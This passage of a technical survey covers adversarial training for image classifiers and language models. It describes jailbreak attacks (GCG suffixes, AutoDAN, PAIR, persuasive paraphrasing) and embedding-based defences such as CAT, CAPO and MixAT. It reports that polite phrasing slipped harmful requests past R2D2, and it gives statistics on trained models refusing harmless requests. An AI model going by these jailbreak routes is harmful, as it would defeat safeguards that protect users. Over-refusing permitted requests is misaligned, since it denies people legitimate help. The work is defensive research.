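| Gradient alignment | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

LIET removes label information during training to prevent collapse, and NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs around each image. Both come within about half a point of the best PGD result and take roughly 40% as long. The plain PGD row is a less suitable baseline because it apparently lacks weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training. Pan and Yao say they used averaging for every method, but they report PGD with averaging in a separate row.

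Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a validation set, which may be one from before a collapse. FGSM's 37.28% therefore does not mean that it has become reliable.

These scores can't be compared directly with SLAT's because the network, schedule and checkpoint selection all differ. In its own experiment, SLAT was 4.0 points less robust than PGD and took 27% as long. N-FGSM, which adds noise to the input and doesn't perturb hidden layers, was 2.7 points less robust than PGD with weight averaging and took 28% as long. The N-FGSM paper, *Make Some Noise* (2022), also reports that N-FGSM was slightly more robust than gradient alignment on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 45.63% against 43.85% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

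The need for protection against collapse also depends on whether the model is pretrained. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found FGSM surprisingly stable during fine-tuning, so hidden perturbations may help less there than in training from scratch.

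## When robustness at a hidden layer protects the input

Training against hidden perturbations, as in SLAT, covers every pixel attack only if the hidden region contains every change in the activations that an allowed pixel change can cause. A much larger region has a drawback, because the model must then resist changes that no image can produce.

### The containment argument

Let $h$ again stand for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it. An attacker who may change the input by at most $\varepsilon$ can cause the following changes at the hidden layer:

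$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \{\,h(x+\delta)-h(x) \;:\; \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Suppose that a hidden region $\mathcal{H}$ contains all of $\mathcal{R}(x)$, and that $g$ gives the correct label at $h(x)+v$ for every $v$ in $\mathcal{H}$. Any attacked input $x+\delta$ reaches $g$ as $h(x)+v$ for some $v$ in $\mathcal{R}(x)$. That $v$ also lies in $\mathcal{H}$, so the network classifies the attacked input correctly.

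*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the same reasoning at the network's final layer. The method constructs a convex set that contains every final activation an attacker can reach. If the predicted class is the same throughout the set, no allowed perturbation can change it. The set may also include activations the attacker can't reach, so the method can flag an image that is safe.

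A Lipschitz constant gives a simple region that is large enough. It is a number $L$ that limits how much $h$ can stretch distances:

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\| \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\| \;\le\; L\varepsilon$$

A hidden radius of $L\varepsilon$ is therefore sufficient. If $g$ is correct everywhere within a hidden radius $r$ of $h(x)$, the whole network stays correct under input changes of up to $r/L$. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) obtains guarantees this way. Its $g$ is convex, so the tangent plane of $g$ at $h(x)$ gives a safe hidden radius, and dividing that radius by the Lipschitz constant of $h$ gives a safe radius at the input.

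For a linear layer with a separate limit on each pixel, $L$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one activation. A 3 × 3 convolution over three colour channels has 27 weights per output. If each has size 0.1, $L = 2.7$, and pixel changes of 8/255 can shift an activation by up to 21.6/255. A hidden radius of 8/255, as in SLAT, would cover little more than a third of that distance. The constants of successive layers multiply, so three layers with $L = 2.7$ have a combined bound of about 19.7. Deeper in the network, the bound can be much larger than any shift a real attack causes.

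Adversarial training does not establish that $g$ is correct throughout $\mathcal{H}$. The inner attack tries only a few points in the region, and only for training images. Containment ensures that the search region includes every real attack, but a guarantee requires a separate proof for each image.

### The cost of a region that is too large

Consider two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which an attacker can each change by 0.1. The true class depends only on $x_2$, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Let the first layer compute

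$$z_1 = 10x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = -10x_1 + x_2$$

The sum $z_1+z_2 = 2x_2$ is then 2 or −2. A pixel attack can change it by at most 0.2, so a classifier that uses its sign is completely robust to this attack.

A pixel attack can shift either activation by up to 1.1, so a hidden region with the same limit for every activation needs a radius of 1.1 to contain every pixel attack. But this region also allows both activations to rise by 1.1 at once, which raises their sum by 2.2 and reverses its sign. No pixel attack can raise both by that much, because a large rise in $z_1$ requires a rise in $x_1$, which lowers $z_2$.

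No other choice of later layers would help. For any given $x_1$, the two classes are only 2 apart in each activation, so their hidden regions of radius 1.1 overlap. Training against the whole region would therefore penalise a classifier that real attacks cannot fool.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* treats unreachable activations as an advantage. It aims to remove failures that developers did not anticipate, such as trojans, and an attack on hidden activations may trigger such a failure without the input that normally triggers it. This benefit matters less when the threat is pixel changes within a known limit.

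### How rescaling evades a fixed radius

A fixed radius may be large enough at the start of training and too small later, because training can change the scale of the activations. Take a network with one input $x$, one hidden activation $h = a\cdot x$ and the output $w\cdot h$. Let the input attack and the hidden attack each have a radius of 0.1.

| $a$ | $w$ | Output | Change from the input attack | Change from the hidden attack |
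|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | $x$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Both settings compute the same function, so an attacker who perturbs the input can do equal damage to either. But the hidden attack is only a tenth as effective after the rescaling. Training against hidden perturbations alone could therefore reduce its loss by raising $a$ and lowering $w$, without making the model more robust to input attacks. In the containment argument, $L$ equals $a$, so the rescaled network needs a hidden radius of 1 instead of 0.1.

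ReLU networks allow the same change, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and the next layer can divide by 10. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, discourages this change, which raises $a^2+w^2$ from 2 to 100.01 in the example.

Because of rescaling, smaller gradients at the hidden activation would also not be enough to show that SLAT's gradient penalty had made a network flatter. Rescaling lowers the gradient there, $w$, from 1 to 0.1, but the gradient at the input, $a\cdot w$, stays at 1. Park and Lee found smaller gradients at the input as well, which rescaling between layers cannot explain.

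One remedy is to measure the perturbation relative to the normal variation of each activation. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of activation $i$ on clean data, the limit becomes

$$\max_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{s_i} \le \rho$$

If $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $\rho = 0.1$, the hidden radius is $0.1a$, and the hidden attack changes the output by $w\times 0.1a = 0.1$ for both settings in the table. Normalising each activation separately also allows for differences in scale within a layer.

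However, a normalised radius does not guarantee containment. An activation that is almost always zero on clean images has a tiny $s_i$, so it can barely move within the limit, even though a pixel attack may be able to switch it on. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* reports no clear difference between normalised and ordinary distances. Those experiments fine-tuned existing models and tried several radii, which may have made normalisation matter less. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to keep the attack away from irrelevant parts of the hidden space.

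### Which layers SLAT has to perturb

Park and Lee tested how SLAT's results depend on which hidden layers it perturbs. They added perturbations at the ends of different blocks of a Wide ResNet-28-10, where conv1 is the earliest block and conv4 the latest. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Perturbed blocks, in addition to the input | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
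| conv1 and conv2 | 85.91 | 47.06 | 44.62 |
| conv3 and conv4 | 84.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All four | 81.41 | 47.3 | 43.58 |

Every version also perturbed the input with a single step, so the model with late perturbations was trained with FGSM plus those perturbations. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, the same as with FGSM alone. Adding late perturbations therefore failed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but the experiment did not test training on hidden perturbations alone, at any depth.

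Park and Lee suggest that perturbing too many layers may over-regularise the network. That fits the results for the model with all four blocks perturbed, which lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy and gained nothing under AutoAttack, but not those for the model with late perturbations, whose clean accuracy was almost as high as SLAT's. They also conjecture that training mainly needs to restore linearity from the early layers onward. A perturbation at conv3 penalises only the gradient through the layers after it, so the earlier layers can still make the loss strongly nonlinear between a clean image and the edge of the allowed region.

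The test used a step of 8/255 at every layer, so it cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of perturbation size. If pixel attacks shift the activations of conv3 and conv4 by much more than 8/255, the perturbations at those layers may have been too small. Repeating the test with each layer's radius set from the shifts that real attacks cause would separate the two explanations.

### Fine-tuning the hidden layers of a robust model

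Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, did set the hidden radius in this way. For layer $i$, they made it proportional to the average largest shift that input attacks cause:

$$\varepsilon_i \;\propto\; \operatorname{mean}_x\,\|h_i(x)-h_i(x^{\text{adv}})\|_\infty$$

This radius grows with the activations, so scaling them up does not make the allowed perturbation relatively smaller. The radius can still be too small for images whose activations shift more than average. It can also be too large in most directions, because it lets every activation move as far as the most affected one.

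Kumari and colleagues used these radii to run PGD attacks on the hidden layers of networks already trained against PGD attacks on their inputs. On every dataset they studied, accuracy was lower under the hidden attacks than under the input attack. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last layers.

This fragility does not necessarily expose the model to real attackers, because attacks on the hidden layer may use activations that no image can produce. Kumari and colleagues note a similar asymmetry in Lipschitz constants. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of the constants of its two parts, so the network is stable if both parts are, but it can also be stable when they are not.

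They also tried to exploit the hidden weakness by changing the pixels. Their Latent Attack first finds a harmful hidden perturbation and then searches for a pixel change that reproduces it. On CIFAR-10 it left 47.46% accuracy, compared with 47.41% for PGD-10, and on CIFAR-100 it was only 0.14 points stronger than PGD-10. On MNIST it was 1.74 points stronger than PGD-100. In these tests, the Latent Attack found little vulnerability to pixel changes that PGD had missed. *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (2021) is evidence that other defences are more vulnerable. Its attack also uses features from intermediate layers, and it reduced the accuracy of several models whose developers had reported high robustness to PGD.

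Feature-layer fine-tuning was introduced by Kumari and colleagues as latent adversarial training, but "latent adversarial training" now usually refers to a method for language models. Feature-layer fine-tuning starts from a PGD-trained classifier. For each batch, it runs one PGD attack on the input and another on a chosen hidden layer, then updates the model using a weighted average of the two losses. The table compares it with continued PGD training and with random noise in the hidden layer, each for one to five epochs. Results are percentage accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones.

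| Dataset | Continued PGD training | Hidden noise | Feature-layer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 |
| SVHN | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 |
| MNIST | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 |

Feature-layer fine-tuning was 4 to 7 points more robust than continued PGD training on four datasets and 0.4 points more robust on MNIST. Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet. Random noise had little effect, so the direction of the hidden perturbations mattered. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the robustness figures, like YOPO's, may be somewhat too high.

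The best layer for CIFAR-10 was fairly deep, unlike in SLAT. The PGD attack on the input already protected these models against catastrophic overfitting, so the hidden perturbations were not needed for that purpose, which may explain the difference.

The method doesn't save computation, because it needs a finished PGD-trained model and each further update requires a full PGD attack on the input as well as the hidden attack. A one-step hidden attack would require less computation, but training with it gave only 48.83% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.84% for the multi-step version and 47.12% for continued PGD training.

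### Convex layerwise adversarial training

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, built the hidden region so that it contains the input attack by construction. Their method, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), works through the network one layer at a time. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, describe its stages. Stage $j$ works as follows:

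1. Freeze the layers before layer $j$.
2. For each image, compute a region that encloses all the activations that the allowed inputs can produce there.
3. Search that region with PGD for the activations that raise the loss most.
4. Train the remaining layers on those activations, with a gradual transition from the loss of the previous stage.

The first stage is ordinary PGD training on the input. The regions in later stages are zonotopes, which consist of a centre $c$ plus a combination of fixed directions $d_i$:

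$$z = c + \sum_i e_i d_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

Unlike a single radius, a zonotope can represent that two activations move together. In the earlier example with two pixels, the directions are $(1,-1)$ for $x_1$ and $(0.1, 0.1)$ for $x_2$. Their combinations are exactly the changes that the pixels can cause, so the sum $z_1+z_2$ changes by at most 0.2. The region also grows with the weights, so rescaling the activations gives no advantage.

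A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. A ReLU adds error only if its input can be either negative or positive, because the zonotope must then enclose the graph on both sides of its bend. For an input between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the enclosing region has an area of $-l\cdot u$. This area is 1 for a range from −1 to 1, but only 0.19 for a range of the same width from −0.1 to 1.9. COLT therefore penalizes $-l\cdot u$, which pushes the network towards ReLUs that stay on or stay off under attack.

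Without this penalty, the regions can become too large. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong hidden attacks are easy to find in a loose region and tend to lie far from its boundary. Training on them does not necessarily tighten the region. COLT has to control region size separately, and Balunovic and Vechev chose a different penalty strength and training radius for each stage.

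PGD can still miss a harmful point inside the zonotope, and COLT saves time during training by estimating some bounds with random projections. Training therefore doesn't prove robustness, so a verifier checks each test image afterwards. According to the code page of SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

De Palma and colleagues retrained COLT on CIFAR-10 and compared it with their own method, IBP-R. IBP-R attacks only the input, but over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be protected, and penalises uncertain ReLUs throughout the network at once. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Verified accuracy is the percentage of images that the verifier proved are classified correctly under every allowed perturbation.

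| Pixel limit | Method | Clean | Under attack | Verified | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37 | 65.66 | 61.88 | 8.5 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19 | 66.39 | 61.97 | 2.6 |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94 | 31.68 | 28.73 | 2.9 |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43 | 31.89 | 27.87 | 1.6 |

These times come from a faster rewrite of COLT. The original code took about 48 hours at 2/255 on the same hardware. COLT's accuracy is also low at the usual limit of 8/255, where it classified only 52% of clean images correctly. The PGD-trained classifiers of Park and Lee and of Mądry and colleagues reached about 85% to 87%. Part of that gap is due to COLT's smaller networks, which had only four or five layers.

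IBP-R matched COLT's verified accuracy at 2/255 and came within a percentage point of it at 8/255, without attacking any hidden layer. The hidden attack therefore seems unnecessary even for producing a model that a verifier can check. At 8/255, a certified training method that directly minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss reached 34.42% verified accuracy, higher than both, but its network had about eight times as many weights.

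## Perturbing the token embeddings of language models

Token-level attacks such as GCG are slow because they have to search for tokens, and each GCG step runs the model forward on 512 candidate suffixes. An attack on the embeddings needs no search because it can use the gradient from one forward and one backward pass to shift the embeddings of every token in a prompt at once.

Perturbing embeddings saves computation only by avoiding the search. Embeddings enter the model at its first layer, so every attack step still runs through all the layers. Zhu and colleagues found no benefit from YOPO's extra updates on word embeddings.

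Researchers first perturbed embeddings to improve scores on ordinary text. Miyato and colleagues did this for text classifiers in 2017, and Zhu and colleagues followed with FreeLB in 2019. FreeLB's attack raises the loss on the correct label, but someone attacking a chatbot wants a particular harmful answer, so a defence needs a different inner attack.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method for chatbots continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each harmful training example consists of a request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Write $e(x)$ for the embeddings of the request and $f_\theta(y\mid\cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives to an answer. For each batch, CAT does the following:

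1. Add a perturbation $\delta$ to $e(x)$, with a separate vector $\delta_i$ for every token.
2. Run one full pass and move $\delta$ in the direction that makes $\hat y$ more likely.
3. Shorten any $\delta_i$ that is longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat from the second point until ten steps are complete.
5. Update the weights on the perturbed requests and on ordinary conversations.

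With $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the shortening, one attack step is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid e(x)+\delta^t)\right)$$

The weight update reduces the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta) + \tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y_u\mid e(x_u))$$

The first term trains the model towards the safe answer and the second trains it away from the harmful one. The third uses an ordinary request $x_u$ and its answer $y_u$, because a model trained on the first two terms alone can learn to refuse everything. Seven out of eight training examples are ordinary. The second term has no lower limit, so the model could keep reducing the loss by making $\hat y$ less and less likely. To prevent this, CAT cuts the term's gradient to a thousandth once the term passes a threshold.

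The radius $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the average length of a token embedding. It was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For the smaller Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, the main text gives 0.1 and the appendix 0.3. CAT trains only small adapters (LoRA) in the model's linear layers, so the embeddings stay fixed and the model cannot weaken the attack by enlarging them.

### Training without ordinary data

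Xhonneux and colleagues also developed continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), which needs no ordinary conversations. It uses the same embedding attack with a loss that teaches the model to prefer one answer to another. If $f_0$ is the model before training, CAPO minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid e(x))} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid e(x))} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

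The difference between the two logarithms measures how much more the trained model favours the safe answer under attack than the original model does without an attack. The loss is zero when this difference equals $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, so the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one have to grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Beyond that point the loss rises again, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

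The perturbations are essential to reducing GCG's success rate. Training with ten attack steps lowered the rate by 52.5 percentage points on Gemma-2B and 25 points on Phi-3-mini. The same training without perturbations lowered it by only 2.5 points on Gemma-2B and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini.

A single step of full size $\varepsilon$ lowered it by 62.5 points on Gemma-2B, but reduced knowledge and reasoning scores slightly more. This change removes three quarters of CAPO's computation, judging by the pass counts of Xhonneux and colleagues. They tested the one-step version on only one model and only against GCG, so catastrophic overfitting remains possible.

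They also varied the radius for Gemma-2B. According to the main text, a larger radius made the model more robust and less capable, but the appendix describes the reverse.

### The cost compared with R2D2

R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench* (2024), is the token-level baseline. It trains with similar losses for harmful and ordinary data, but its inner attack is GCG. Running GCG from scratch for every batch would take too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and improves them with a few GCG steps at a time as the model changes. Xhonneux and colleagues give these counts:

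| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward + backward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 + 5 | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 |
| Harmful examples per batch | 32 of 256 | 8 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes over all of training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

Their headline figure of 299 times less computation is for CAPO compared with R2D2. By the same counts, CAT uses about 708 times less than R2D2. It needs fewer attacks than CAPO because most of its examples are ordinary.

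The difference in training time is much smaller, about a factor of ten. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) list 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards for R2D2, a figure they take from Mazeika and colleagues. Their own CAT run on Zephyr-7B took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two of these cards. R2D2 therefore used 128 GPU-hours and CAT about 13. One likely reason is that GCG's trial evaluations are forward passes, which a graphics card can process in large batches. Differences in software may explain some of the rest.

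### Robustness to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models against GCG and two attacks that produce readable prompts. AutoDAN searches for these prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

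| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
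| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The source contains two inconsistencies about Zephyr-7B. Its table labels as CAPO a result that the main text attributes to CAT, and the main text gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40% instead of 60%.

CAT reduced GCG's success rate to 17.5% or less on every model, even though it doesn't train on suffixes. It was much less effective against PAIR, which rewrites requests. PAIR succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-mini and only 12.5 percentage points less often on Mistral-7B.

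R2D2 resisted GCG completely but refused more than half of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it rejected "Tell me a story" but answered a politer version, and that polite phrasing could also get a harmful request answered. The harmful training examples are mostly blunt commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse blunt phrasing. CAT reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. With the chat format, the CAT version of Zephyr-7B refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions, compared with 308 for R2D2 and none for the original model.

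PAIR's results also depend heavily on how researchers run it. When Dékány and colleagues tested the published Zephyr-7B models, PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests against CAT and on 7.5% against R2D2, which reverses the order in the table. They used a slightly different set of 40 requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

### Whether the embedding region contains text attacks

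Zhu and colleagues describe an adversary that perturbs embeddings as strictly stronger than one that changes text, because it can also produce vectors that belong to no word. This is not true of CAT's adversary, which can move each embedding only a short distance. CAT's training region therefore leaves out some text attacks, although the containment argument requires it to include them all.

Suppose two tokens have embeddings of length 1, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. The distance between them is

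$$\sqrt{2-2\cos\varphi}$$

If two token embeddings point in unrelated directions, $\cos\varphi$ is about 0 and the distance between them is about 1.41, or 28 times a radius of 0.05. The second token lies within that radius of the first only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.99875. Even a radius of 0.3 requires a similarity of at least 0.955, so a ball this small will rarely contain any token other than the one at its centre.

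CAT's perturbation also keeps the number of tokens fixed, while a GCG suffix adds tokens and a rephrased request can change their number and order. CAT's robustness to text attacks must therefore come from generalising beyond the region it trains on.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that models with a higher loss under the embedding attack also had a higher loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce, and all the models were versions of Gemma-2B trained with CAPO. This is weak evidence about other models and does not cover rewritten requests.

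A larger radius does not solve the problem. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, retrained CAT with a radius of $10^7$, so that only the number of attack steps limited the perturbation. The region then contained every possible token swap, but an attack that generates new prompts still succeeded on 88% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 92% for Qwen2.5-14B. The inner attack finds only one point in the region for each training prompt in each batch, and it never changes the prompt's length. No model could resist the whole region anyway. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, an unlimited embedding attack broke every model, including those trained with CAT.

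### A theory of why the robustness carries over

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) explains the generalisation with a much simpler model. It has one attention layer, without the nonlinear softmax, and solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, where $w$ is new for every prompt, followed by an $x_q$ whose $y_q$ the model has to predict. The model first multiplies each $x$ by an embedding matrix.

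During training, the adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to $\varepsilon$. The test adversary instead changes the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each before the model embeds them, as a stand-in for a jailbreak suffix. For a model trained on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, Fu and Wang prove that the error $\mathcal{R}$ under the test attack satisfies

$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

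The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. The $O(\cdot)$ notation omits constant factors. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound on error under an input attack.

Their formula for the trained model suggests how this works. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, a long prompt and a single stretching factor $\sigma$, it reduces to

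$$\hat y_q \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}\;\hat w\,x_q, \qquad \hat w = \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$$

Here $\hat w$ is an estimate of $w$ from the examples. For $\sigma = 1$, the fraction in front is 1 at $\varepsilon = 0$, 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 3$. The suffix attack distorts $\hat w$, so a smaller fraction weakens the attack's effect, but it also shrinks the correct prediction. With a very large radius, the model always predicts almost zero, so no attack can change its output, but the model is useless. The theorem permits this outcome because the constant $O(1)$ does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ grows.

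The theory therefore shows how robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, with some loss of accuracy. It does not explain the gap between tokens, because its test adversary also makes small numerical changes instead of swapping words.

The bound is lowest when no singular value is too large or too small. CAT does not control these values, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on their spread, $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. They call the result ER-CAT. They tested six models with 100 harmful requests, attacking each five times. The table gives success rates and a utility score, which is the length-adjusted percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to an older model's.

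| Model | GCG: CAT → ER-CAT | PAIR: CAT → ER-CAT | Utility: original | Utility: CAT → ER-CAT | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 | 76.9 | 36.7 → 65.1 | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 → 29.1 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 → 65.8 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 86.0 | 45.7 → 29.7 | 21% |
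| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 → 74.1 | 25% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 → 40.4 | 36% |

ER-CAT's clearest gain was on Llama-2-7B, where both attack success rates fell and utility hardly changed. On Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, ER-CAT recovered much of the utility lost under CAT, but PAIR succeeded more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT lost 16 points of utility and made a small gain in robustness.

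It is unclear how much of this is due to the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why utility rose and robustness fell on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Fu and Wang also found that raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0 made little difference. Running plain CAT with a weight of 0.1 would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the weight.

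### Starting from rephrased requests

Since a small ball around a request does not reach its paraphrases, Dékány and colleagues move the centre of the ball. In half of its training batches, their method, MixAT, first replaces each harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. The other half use the original requests, as in CAT. With $R(x)$ for the set of paraphrases, the new part of the training region is

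$$\{\,e(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The table gives the success rates of PAP, PAIR and GCG on 40 requests. PAP is the paraphrasing attack that also supplies the training paraphrases. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of six attacks or the plain request succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless requests answered in XSTest, a set of 250 questions designed to expose excessive refusal.

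| Model | Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| | R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| | CAT | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| | Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
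| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 30.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 27.5 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 47.2 |

MixAT's largest gains over CAT are against rewritten requests, including those from PAIR, an attack not used in its training. MixAT is weakest against GCG, which succeeded more often against it than against CAT on Llama-3-8B. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training data reduced GCG's success rate on that model to 2.5%, and the rate at which at least one attack succeeded to 15%. It also increased training time on an H200 card from 1 hour and 40 minutes to almost 13 hours.

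Combining paraphrasing and perturbation in the same example helps. When a version of MixAT trained on paraphrases and perturbed original requests separately, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr-7B and 37.5% for Llama-3-8B. MixAT also needs to generate its attacks against the current model as training proceeds. When the attacks were computed once on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% for Llama-3-8B.

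On Zephyr-7B, MixAT took 4 hours on two A100 cards, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes for CAT. But MixAT made only 300 weight updates to CAT's 760, so each of its updates took about 50% longer. Both methods produce models that refuse many harmless questions. MixAT reduced the share of XSTest questions that Llama-3-8B answered from 98% to 40%.

### Generating prompts from harmful answers

Hu and colleagues attribute CAT's remaining weakness to its small set of harmful requests, which covers few of the ways people might phrase them. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that could plausibly have led to a given harmful answer. For each harmful behaviour, they sampled 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and ran CAT's embedding attack on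 those.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss over real prompts differs from the average over generated prompts by at most $2B\tau$. $B$ bounds the size of the loss, and $\tau$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. The two averages cannot differ by more than $2B$ in any case, so the result is informative only if $\tau$ is well below 1, but the paper does not estimate $\tau$.

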